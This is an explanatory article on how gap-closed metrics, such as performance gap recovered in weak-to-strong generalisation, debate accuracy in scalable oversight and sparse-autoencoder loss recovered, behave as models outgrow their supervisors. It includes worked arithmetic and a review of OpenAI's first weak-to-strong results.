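# Gap-closed fractions in AI alignment: how they change as models grow and supervisors fall behind

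## What is a gap-closed fraction, and in what ways can the gap grow?

A gap-closed fraction, or recovered fraction, places a method's result on a scale between two reference results, where 0 is the result without the method and 1 is the best attainable result. A method that scores 0.5 has closed half the gap. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, compute such fractions when they train a capable model on a less capable model's labels, when they help a poorly informed judge assess a better informed system, and when they rebuild a model's internal activity from simpler parts. They care mostly about models larger than the ones they can test, so how the fraction changes with model size matters as well as its value.

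### Why a weak model stands in for a person

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. The method works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human rater could not reliably judge whether that code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. When researchers took up this problem, no system exceeded people across the board, so they could not directly test how well people supervise one that does.

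In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an experimental design in which the model does better on some task than ordinary participants and worse than experts. The ordinary participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the result at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read, while chatting with an unreliable assistant model. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

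Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model and used a large model to represent a system that surpasses its supervisor. The experiment works with any two models of different ability on any task with known answers, and it is quick to repeat, so researchers can vary the model sizes over a very wide range. The design relies on the expectation that a large model's initial training on huge amounts of text (pretraining) already gives it most of the ability a task needs, so the supervisor only has to draw that ability out. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also treats the weak model as a stand-in for humans and the strong model as a stand-in for systems much smarter than humans.

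Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiment differs from humans supervising more capable models. A future model that has learned from human writing will be good at predicting human mistakes, whereas the large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. Future models may therefore be more likely to copy their supervisors' mistakes. Pretraining text also contains many examples of human-level performance on the test tasks, and an ability that appears in the text is probably easier to draw out than one that doesn't. Either difference would make laboratory scores too optimistic.

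### Performance gap recovered

The experiment produces three numbers. Researchers first finetune a small model (train it further on one task) using correct labels. This is the *weak supervisor*, and its test score is the floor. The supervisor then labels a fresh set of examples, errors and all, and the researchers finetune a large model on those labels to get the *strong student*. Finally they finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. The score of that copy is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of everything the large model can do on the task. Performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three:

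$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the strong student 70% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5.

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, points out that this is odd because the training objective rewards perfect copying. A positive PGR depends on the student disagreeing with some of its labels, mostly where they are wrong. The formula doesn't keep PGR between 0 and 1, so a student that ends up worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

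PGR is unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 79% and a ceiling at 80%, a one-point error in measuring the student can move PGR from 0 to 1. Researchers deal with this by choosing cases where the gap is large. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because all three models were nearly perfect on them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's 2026 study, picked their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial and the small one did better than chance. Bowman and colleagues had done something similar with people, leaving out the one participant in each group of five whose unaided score beat the model's. These choices are sensible, but they mean that published fractions describe selected cases.

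PGR also depends on the unit used to measure performance. Burns and colleagues mostly use accuracy. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The theoretical paper *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses excess risk, the amount by which a model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error. Excess risk falls as a model improves, but the fraction keeps its meaning because its numerator and denominator both change sign. Any unit that is a straight-line function of accuracy gives the same PGR, but other units can change it. Converting 60%, 70% and 80% into log-odds (the logarithm of right answers over wrong ones) lowers the PGR in the example from 0.50 to 0.45, even though the models are the same.

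The ceiling requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues use these labels for measurement, but note that nobody will have them for tasks that only superhuman models can solve. PGR can therefore be computed in experiments that simulate such tasks, but not for the tasks themselves.

### The same fraction in oversight and in interpretability

Scalable oversight methods help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system. In debate, the most studied method, two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. The natural floor is the judge's accuracy without help, and the natural ceiling is its accuracy with all the relevant information. The gap-closed fraction is the judge's assisted accuracy minus the floor, divided by the ceiling minus the floor.

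*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports all three numbers. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not see. Language-model judges answered 48% of questions correctly from the question alone, 75.6% after a debate and 92.5% when they could read the story. The paper does not report a gap-closed fraction, but these accuracies give 0.62 for debate. In consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong, the judges reached 54%, a fraction of about 0.13.

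The results for human judges show how much the gap-closed fraction depends on the ceiling. People scored 60% unaided and 88% after a debate. The researchers did not test people who had access to the story. They took a ceiling of 89% from an earlier study and warned that the true figure is probably higher, because they had kept only questions that careful readers always got right. Debate closes 0.97 of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, but 0.70 if it is 100%.

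In these experiments the judge is weaker only in that it lacks a text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also used less capable models as judges and added mathematics, logic and science questions. On the reading tasks the floor and ceiling are the same, but are called "QA without article" and "QA with article". A mathematics question has no article to withhold, so no informed version of the same judge can serve as the ceiling, and only the answer key remains. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses expert supervision as the ceiling, and assesses its method by how closely the result under a non-expert approaches what an expert's supervision could achieve.

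Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, has its own version. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a model's internal activations from a small number of active features, ideally ones that a person can recognise. To find out how much the rebuilding loses, researchers run the language model on the same text three times: intact, with the activations at one point replaced by the reconstruction, and with those activations set to zero. Each run yields a cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word or word fragment. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the *loss recovered* as

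$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, $H_0$ the loss with the activations deleted and $H_{\text{orig}}$ the loss of the intact model. If the three are 2.4, 10 and 2.0, the reconstruction recovers 7.6 out of 8.0, or 0.95.

Loss recovered uses the same formula as PGR, but the floor is the model with activations deleted instead of the weak supervisor, the reconstruction replaces the student, and the ceiling is the intact model. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes it equivalently as one minus the share of the loss still missing, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues to use it. This floor is artificial, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) objects that deleting activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score high. A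 loss recovered of 0.95 therefore means something very different from a PGR of 0.95.

### Units for the distance between two models

The capability gap, the difference in ability between a supervisor and the model it supervises, also needs a unit. One option is accuracy on a task. Another is Elo, a rating system from chess in which a fixed difference in points corresponds to a fixed probability of winning, so a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

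Studies that vary model size usually count training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines as a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers compare totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The models that Burns and colleagues used span seven orders, so the largest took about ten million times the compute of the smallest. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI systems, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, one order of magnitude takes about a year and seven months, and seven take about eleven years.

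Most experiments cover a much smaller range. EleutherAI's strong model has 16 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as its weak one. By the group's rule of thumb, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the gap in compute is a factor of about 256, or 2.4 orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI describes training compute as a useful proxy for capability, but the proxy works best within one family of models that share an architecture and pretraining dataset, like the models Burns and colleagues used. A gap in compute also doesn't convert into a gap in accuracy at a fixed rate. On an easy task, two models whose training compute differs by several orders of magnitude may both score close to 100%, which leaves almost no gap to recover.

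### Three ways for the gap to grow

The gap between a supervisor and a student can widen in three ways. The student can get larger while the supervisor stays the same, the supervisor can get weaker while the student stays the same, or both can grow, with the student growing faster. The table shows invented numbers for each case, starting from the earlier example.

| Case | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | Gap | PGR |
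|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 70% | 80% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| Larger student, same supervisor | 60% | 72% | 90% | 30 points | 0.40 |
| Weaker supervisor, same student model | 50% | 68% | 80% | 30 points | 0.60 |
| Both larger, further apart | 65% | 80% | 95% | 30 points | 0.50 |

The gap is 30 points in each of the last three rows, but PGR is different in each. PGR can also move in the opposite direction from the student's accuracy. With the larger student, accuracy rises from 70% to 72% but PGR falls, because the ceiling rises more than accuracy does. With the weaker supervisor, accuracy drops to 68% but PGR rises, because the floor drops more than accuracy does.

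Something like this happens with real models. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose as the student grew and fell as the supervisor shrank, while on chess puzzles it fell in both cases. How PGR scales therefore depends on which model is changing, and a graph of PGR against gap size alone mixes cases where it may rise with cases where it may fall.

The three cases arise in different situations. Human abilities do not grow with each generation of models, so unaided human supervision of increasingly capable models resembles a larger student under a fixed supervisor. Weakening the supervisor is mostly a convenience for experimenters, who cannot easily train a student larger than their largest model but can always choose a smaller supervisor. Both the student and the supervisor grow when developers use one generation of models to supervise the next, and the gap widens if each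 jump is bigger than the last.

Oversight experiments also vary the strength of the overseer or of the model it oversees. Kenton and colleagues varied the judge's strength while keeping the debaters fixed, and in other runs compared debaters of different strength. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also holds the stronger models fixed while changing the judge. Its method, in which two advisers work towards agreement, beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge and trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with the stronger ones. This result comes from a single pair of advisers, but it suggests that which method works better can depend on how far behind the judge is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) rates the overseer and the overseen system separately by general capability, so either can change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026)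 summarises those results, reporting that debate had the highest success rate at a fixed Elo gap and that success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

Reconstructions fit this scheme only partly. The language model can grow while the autoencoder stays the same size, or both can grow together. But using a smaller autoencoder on the same language model does not change the intact or deleted loss, so the gap stays the same and only the reconstruction gets worse.

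## What does a constant fraction of a widening gap leave unrecovered?

A method that recovers half of every gap leaves the other half, and half of a large gap is more than half of a small one. The *shortfall* is the part left over. If $G$ stands for the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling, and $f$ for the recovered fraction, the shortfall is

$$S = (1 - f)\,G$$

In the earlier example (supervisor 60%, student 70%, ceiling 80%), the shortfall is half of the 20-point gap, or 10 points. This is how much worse the strong model does than it would have done with correct labels. The supervisor's score cancels out of the formula, leaving ceiling minus student, so the supervisor affects the shortfall only through the student's score.

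Suppose a larger student has a ceiling of 95%, while the supervisor still scores 60% and the method still recovers half of the gap. The gap is now 35 points, so the student reaches 77.5% and falls 17.5 points short of its ceiling. To bring the shortfall back to 10 points, the student would have to score 85%, recovering 25 of the 35 points, or about 0.71 of the gap.

### The condition for a level shortfall

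The shortfall stays level if the unrecovered share, $1 - f$, shrinks by the same factor by which the gap grows. If the gap goes from $G_0$ to $G_1$ and the fraction from $f_0$ to $f_1$, the condition is

$$1 - f_1 = (1 - f_0)\,\frac{G_0}{G_1}$$

In the example the gap grew by a factor of 1.75, so the unrecovered share has to drop from 0.5 to 0.29 to keep the unrecovered amount constant. If the gap doubled three times, the recovered fraction would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, then about 0.94.

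When the supervisor stays fixed, the same condition means that the student must gain as many points as the ceiling to keep the shortfall constant. The ceiling rose 15 points, from 80% to 95%, so the student would have to rise from 70% to 85%. A method with a constant fraction of 0.5 recovers only half of each new point. Even a rising fraction may not be enough. At $f = 0.6$ the larger student would score 81%, and the shortfall would grow from 10 points to 14 although the fraction had risen.

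Weakening the supervisor instead leaves the ceiling fixed, so the shortfall grows only if the student gets worse. The three invented cases in the previous section all widened the gap from 20 to 30 points, but the larger student falls 18 points short, the student with the weaker supervisor 12, and the student in the pair where both models grew 15. The 12-point case has the highest PGR, 0.60, but its shortfall is still larger than the 10 points at the start.

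### The trend depends on the unit

The arithmetic above used accuracy. In log-odds, the first student's fraction is 0.45, as before, and the larger student's is only 0.33. For the same models, the fraction is therefore constant in accuracy but falls in log-odds. The reverse also happens, as the table shows for a supervisor that always scores 60%.

| Strong ceiling | Student that recovers half the gap in accuracy | Its fraction in log-odds | Student that recovers half the gap in log-odds | Its fraction in accuracy |
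|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 0.45 | 71.0% | 0.55 |
| 95% | 77.5% | 0.33 | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| 99.5% | 79.75% | 0.20 | 94.5% | 0.87 |

If a student recovers a constant half of the gap in log-odds, its PGR appears to rise from 0.55 to 0.87 when measured in accuracy. So when PGR climbs with student size on a test where the largest models are nearly perfect, some of the rise may come from the choice of unit.

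The two units diverge because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A supervisor at 60% can trail by at most 40 points, so a method that recovers half of the gap leaves at most 20 points unrecovered. Burns and colleagues converted their 22 language datasets to binary classification with roughly balanced classes, so even a supervisor that guessed at random would score about 50% and trail by at most about 50 points.

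Log-odds and Elo have no upper limit. They are the same scale in different units, and one unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. If each test question counts as an opponent and all are equally hard, the students in the second column of the table fall 94, 297 and 681 Elo points short of their ceilings. In accuracy, the same shortfalls are 10, 17.5 and 19.75 percentage points, the last of which is close to the limit of 20.

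Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and it built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models over longer periods. The index combines many benchmarks into one open-ended scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve that gives the expected score at each index value. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in general capability takes models from mostly failing to mostly passing, and after that their scores barely differ.

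### Compute-equivalents

Training compute also has no upper limit, and measuring the shortfall in compute makes it concrete. The *compute-equivalent* of a weakly supervised model is the training compute of a model that performs equally well but was trained on correct labels. To find it, researchers train a series of models of increasing size on correct labels, plot their performance against compute, and find the compute at which the curve reaches the weakly supervised model's score.

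Suppose ordinary models score 60%, 72%, 80%, 85% and 88% as their training compute rises from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, one order of magnitude at a time. The smallest model labels training data for the largest, and this student scores 74%, closing exactly half of the 28-point gap. Since 74% is a quarter of the way from 72% to 80%, interpolation gives an equivalent compute of about $10^{22.25}$ FLOP. The student therefore performs like an ordinary model trained with roughly 560 times less compute than it used. Measured in orders of magnitude of compute, it has recovered 1.25 out of 4, or 0.31 of the gap.

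Each tenfold increase in training compute improves accuracy less than the one before, so the last few points of accuracy require most of the compute. This is why a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 could have a loss recovered of 98.2% even though its developers estimated that the reconstructed model performed like one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, with an added training term that rewards confident predictions, and typically recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. They also describe the result as close to GPT-3.5-level performance. The percentage makes the remaining gap look small, but by the comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 lost most of its lead over that model when trained on the weak labels.

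An example with compute also shows why "constant" can mean several things. Suppose a weakly supervised student always performs like an ordinary model trained with one tenth as much compute, and the supervisor's compute stays at $10^{22}$ FLOP.

| Student's compute (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent (FLOP) | Lag in orders of magnitude | Difference in FLOP | Fraction in orders of magnitude | Fraction in FLOP |
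|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | $10^{23}$ | 1 | $9 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| $10^{26}$ | $10^{25}$ | 1 | $9 \times 10^{25}$ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| $10^{28}$ | $10^{27}$ | 1 | $9 \times 10^{27}$ | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The lag stays at one order of magnitude of compute, while the difference in FLOP grows ten-thousandfold. The gap-closed fraction rises when measured in orders of magnitude but barely changes when measured in FLOP. If the fraction measured in orders of magnitude stayed at 0.5, the lag would grow from one order to two and then three, and the largest student would perform like a model with a thousandth of its compute. One hope behind supervising in several small steps is that the lag will stay bounded.

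Compute-equivalents require a series of ordinary models that differ only in size, and such a series gets harder to assemble once developers improve models by other means. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. A curve of performance against pretraining compute that fits one group would probably not fit the other.

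### Equal differences and equal ratios

The shortfall is the difference between two performances, so it should be measured in a unit where equal differences matter equally. Accuracy works if every error does about the same harm. A one-percentage-point shortfall on a million decisions means 10,000 avoidable errors, whether the ceiling is 50% or 99%.

Ratios are better for comparing a model with what it could have been. A student that errs 2% of the time under a ceiling that errs 1% of the time falls one point short, as does a student that errs 51% of the time under a ceiling that errs 50% of the time. But the first student makes twice as many mistakes as its ceiling, while the second makes only 2% more.

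Ratios suit compute because a tenfold increase has a roughly similar effect on the performance of a small model and a large one, whereas a fixed number of extra FLOP could double a small model's training compute and barely change a large one's. The formula uses orders of magnitude because logarithms turn these ratios into differences. The difference in FLOP still matters to a developer paying for the hardware, but it is a poor measure of how capable the student is.

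A constant ratio can also be expressed as a constant delay. At the growth rate given earlier, a lag of one order of magnitude is about a year and seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a gap between models as a delay. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scores 160 on the cybersecurity version of ECI, about what the best closed models scored six to seven months earlier.

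### Error tolerances and method comparisons

Someone who has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use usually has a limit on errors in mind, and the recovered fraction can't be checked against that limit directly. The student's total error rate is

$$\text{error} = (1 - c) + (1 - f)\,G$$

where $c$ is the strong ceiling as a proportion. The term $1 - c$ covers mistakes the strong model would make even with correct labels. The rest is the shortfall, mistakes it makes because its supervision was poor.

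With $f$ fixed at 0.5, moving from the 80% ceiling to the 95% ceiling cuts the student's total error from 30% to 22.5%, even though the shortfall grows from 10 points to 17.5. The larger student is therefore better if only the number of errors on this test matters. But the shortfall's share of those errors rises from a third to 78%, and with a 99.5% ceiling it would account for nearly all of them. At that point more capability can remove little of the remaining error, so a fixed limit on total error is in effect a limit on the shortfall.

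Suppose a model checks code for security flaws and may be wrong on at most 1 case in 100. Its ceiling accuracy is 99.5%, so it can fall at most half a percentage point short of that. The method has to recover 0.95 of the gap if the supervisor scores 90%, and 0.99 if the supervisor scores 60%. Even a PGR of 0.8 would give error rates of 2.4% and 8.4%, respectively.

A student can also recover the whole gap and still perform poorly. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) tests two strong models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where their ceilings are 7.4% and 12.6%. A student with a PGR of 1 would get at least 87% of the problems wrong. Its shortfall would be zero, so neither the PGR nor the shortfall can replace the student's error rate.

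The measured ceiling may also be too low. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) attributes its strong model's notably poor scores before any finetuning to abilities that had not yet been drawn out. If finetuning on correct labels also leaves some ability unused, the measured PGR is too high. For example, a student that scores 70% with a 60% supervisor has a PGR of 0.5 against a ceiling of 80%. If the true ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.33 and the shortfall is 20 points instead of 10.

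The fraction is often enough for comparing training methods. On a single pair of models and a single dataset, the supervisor and the ceiling are the same for every method, so PGR, student accuracy and shortfall all produce the same ranking. The rankings can differ when results are averaged over several datasets. Suppose method A recovers 0.9 of a 5-point gap and 0.5 of a 40-point gap, while method B recovers 0.5 and 0.7 of the same gaps. Method A has the higher average fraction (0.7 against 0.6), but method B has the smaller average shortfall (about 7 points against 10). Averaging fractions gives a 5-point gap as much weight as a 40-point gap. This makes sense if the datasets merely sample how a method behaves, but much less sense if they represent real uses.

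### How researchers have used the fraction

Burns and colleagues treat full recovery as the goal, and they list as a limitation that they are still far from it in reward modelling, the task of predicting which answers people prefer. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* reports PGR alongside accuracy to show how much room for improvement a model has under different kinds of supervision. This is sensible, since 70% accuracy is good when the ceiling is 71% and disappointing when it is 95%. The same paper calls PGR invalid when the weak model beats the strong ceiling, and for one of its model pairs it leaves PGR blank on two of the four datasets.

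*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses a different ceiling. It starts with a small model that has learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and trains a larger model to imitate the small one's written reasoning. Its measure, Reasoning Gap Recovered, has the same form as PGR, but the ceiling is the larger model after reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation. Accuracy is the share of problems solved at the first attempt. The shortfall is the accuracy lost by skipping reinforcement learning on the larger model, and it can be negative because a student trained by imitation can outperform one trained by reinforcement learning.

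*Discrepancies are Virtue* pairs PGR with the *outperforming ratio*, which needs no ceiling. This ratio divides the excess risk of a strong model trained directly on a small set of correct labels by the excess risk of the weakly supervised student. If the first is 0.06 and the second 0.04, the ratio is 1.5 and weak supervision produced the better model. If the ratio is below 1, a developer would do better to train the strong model directly on the few correct labels, which also saves computation. PGR alone can't show which method is better, because a student may recover most of the gap and still perform worse than the directly trained model.

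*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports PGR for several weak models and concludes that the differences between them "do not provide meaningful insights". That conclusion covers only the paper's own results, but it fits the arithmetic. Changing the weak model changes both the floor and the gap, so two students with equal fractions can differ considerably in quality.

### How fast the frontier is moving

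If human supervisors stay as they are, the gap between them and the models widens as fast as the models improve. At ECI's rate of 14 points a year, a method that recovers a constant half of the gap would fall another 7 points behind each year. For example, if the gap started at 10 points, an invented figure, the unrecovered part would grow from 5 points to 12 in the first year. To keep it at 5, the method would have to recover all 14 of the points added that year.

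| Year | Gap (ECI points) | Shortfall if the fraction stays at 0.5 | Fraction needed to keep the shortfall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 24 | 12 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 38 | 19 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 52 | 26 | 0.90 |

The required fraction rises steeply in the first year and slowly afterwards, because a steady 14 points is a shrinking proportion of the gap. If the gap grew by a constant percentage instead, the unrecovered share would have to shrink by a constant percentage every year.

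The level of the index has also kept rising. On October 23, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, according to Mantell and Stewart. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, has since put the frontier at 174. The two figures may not be comparable, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a switch to a Bayesian statistical model for the index on November 4, 2026, and Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch's earlier table gives it 126.

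ECI compares models with each other and doesn't measure how far they are ahead of the people who supervise them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Mantell and Stewart describe an earlier round in which the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis and fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting results. At the hardest setting of the strategy game Slay the Spire, strong human players win an estimated 85% of games and the best model wins 20%.

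On tasks like these the person is still stronger than the model, so there is no weak-to-strong gap to recover. On others the gap may already be wide. The 14 points a year is how fast the gap could widen if the supervisor doesn't improve, but its present size has to be measured task by task.

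## How did the fraction change with model size in the first weak-to-strong experiments?

OpenAI published the first weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023. Burns and colleagues paired supervisors and students of many sizes on three kinds of task. As the student grew, PGR rose on language tasks and fell on chess puzzles. It stayed low at every size when the task was to predict which answers people prefer. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4, the largest in the study, but few later experiments cover such a wide range of sizes.

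### The models and the tasks

In the GPT-4 family that the study used, the smallest supervisor was trained with about a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute and the largest with about a tenth. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 do not belong to this family, so "GPT-2-level" only describes roughly how capable a supervisor is. The researchers checked their methods against correct labels many times while developing them, but they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets, which makes it less likely that they tuned the methods to the final test.

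The 22 language datasets cover subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Every example is a yes-or-no question. A multiple-choice question becomes several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model judges whether that answer is correct. The supervisor trains on half of each dataset and labels the other half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the answer is correct.

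The chess puzzles come from the website Lichess. The model reads the moves so far and must write the best legal next move. Here the supervisor's label is a single move without a probability.

Reward modelling comes closest to how developers align models in practice. In RLHF, a reward model that predicts people's preferences scores the assistant's answers during training. Burns and colleagues used comparisons from the training of ChatGPT's reward models and measured how often a student picked the answer that the human rater had preferred, but they did not train an assistant.

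### Trends under plain finetuning

In plain finetuning, the student trains only to reproduce the weak labels. Students beat their supervisors on all three tasks at almost every combination of student and supervisor sizes, but the share of the gap they recovered varied widely. Burns and colleagues give this share, the performance gap recovered (PGR), as a percentage, so a PGR of 0.5 becomes 50%.

| Task | PGR | Larger student, same supervisor | Smaller supervisor, same student |
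|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% at the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Falls |
| Chess | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% for small gaps | Falls | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | Little change |

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but its median PGR was about 25% with the smallest supervisor. The figures probably differ because the GPT-2-level supervisor is larger than the smallest one. Burns and colleagues do not state how much compute "GPT-2-level" corresponds to, but PGR on these tasks rises with the supervisor's size.

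The paper computes performance gap recovered (PGR) from accuracy, so some of the rise with student size on language tasks may come from ceilings that approach 100%. It is unclear from the results whether larger students would also recover more of the gap in log-odds.

On chess, small and large students with a very small supervisor solved about the same number of puzzles, while the ceiling rose with student size. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without finetuning. These models had seen many chess games in pretraining, and training on a weak player's moves seems to have made them lose some of their skill. PGR doesn't measure this loss because its floor is the supervisor's score, so a student can have a positive PGR and still be worse than it was before training.

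The gaps in reward modelling are small. All the accuracies that Burns and colleagues plot for this task, including the ceilings, lie between about 60% and 72%, so recovering 10% of even the widest gap raises accuracy by about one percentage point. PGR rarely exceeded 20% even when the supervisor had nearly as much compute as the student, so the low figures don't simply come from pairing very unequal models.

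A smaller experiment on images resembles the chess result. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that classified 56.6% of test images correctly. The students were simple classifiers on top of two larger networks that had learned from images without labels. With the weaker of the two networks, the ceiling was 63.7% and the student reached 60.7%, a PGR of 58%. With the stronger network, the ceiling was 74.9% and the student reached 64.2%, a PGR of 42%. The stronger student was 3.5 points more accurate, but its shortfall from the ceiling was 10.7 points, compared with 3.0 for the weaker one. Two students can't establish a trend, but they show that PGR doesn't always rise with stronger students outside the language tasks.

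### The confidence loss

The method that worked best on language tasks lets the student overrule its supervisor. A loss is the quantity that training reduces, and in plain finetuning it measures how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels. The *auxiliary confidence loss* adds a term that reinforces the student's own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f_t)$$

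CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that differ from a target. For each example, training goes through these steps:

1. The student gives a probability $f$ that the answer is correct. The supervisor's probability, $f_w$, is the weak label.
2. The method turns $f$ into a firm verdict $\hat f_t$, which is 1 if $f$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The threshold moves so that exactly half of the examples in each batch get a 1, because about half of the examples in these datasets have the answer "yes".
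3. The weak label and the verdict combine into a new target, $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha \hat f_t$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's verdict.
4. Training moves $f$ towards this target instead of towards $f_w$.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct and the student gives it 10%. Plain finetuning would pull the student towards 60%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75 the target is only 15%, so the student barely moves. If the student had given the answer 40% and its verdict had still been "no", the target would also have been 15%, and training would have made the student more confident in its "no".

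The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. At the start, the student learns only from the weak labels, which makes sense because its own answers aren't worth reinforcing until it has picked up the task. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the weak labels can still make the student less certain, but the target always lies on the same side of 50% as the student's answer, however sure the supervisor is.

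The confidence loss helps if the student's predictions are more accurate than the supervisor's labels and hurts if they aren't, which probably explains why its effect depends on model size. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain finetuning. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered nearly the whole gap, even with the smallest supervisors. The loss had little effect or did harm when the gap was small, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

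Part of this dependence on size comes from the method, which uses a higher $\alpha$ for the largest students. Burns and colleagues do not report how the largest students did at $\alpha = 0.5$, so their results mix the effect of a more capable student with the effect of more weight on its own predictions.

With the confidence loss, the fraction of the gap closed was nearly 80% for both the smallest supervisor and the GPT-2-level one, compared with about 25% and about half, respectively, under plain finetuning. Supervisor size therefore mattered much less once the student could depart from the supervisor's labels. The paper puts the resulting GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's level. In OpenAI's accompanying summary, Burns and colleagues place the typical result slightly lower, between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and note that the method does not work on ChatGPT preference data.

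EleutherAI later tried the confidence loss with a much smaller gap between the models, using a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The loss beat plain finetuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the improvements were too uneven to rule out chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This fits the original results, in which the loss made little difference for pairs of about this size.

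Discarding doubtful labels was less effective. Burns and colleagues trained the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once their accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

### Overfitting to the weak labels

PGR is positive only if the student copies its weak supervisor imperfectly, and how closely it copies changes during training. Burns and colleagues tracked students' accuracy on correct labels while training them on weak ones. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, accuracy usually rose until the end of training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the student had seen all the training data once.

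These students had not yet seen any example twice, so they were learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual examples, as a model does in ordinary overfitting. They seem to have learned this pattern after the task itself, so a student with a much weaker supervisor can perform better partway through training than at the end.

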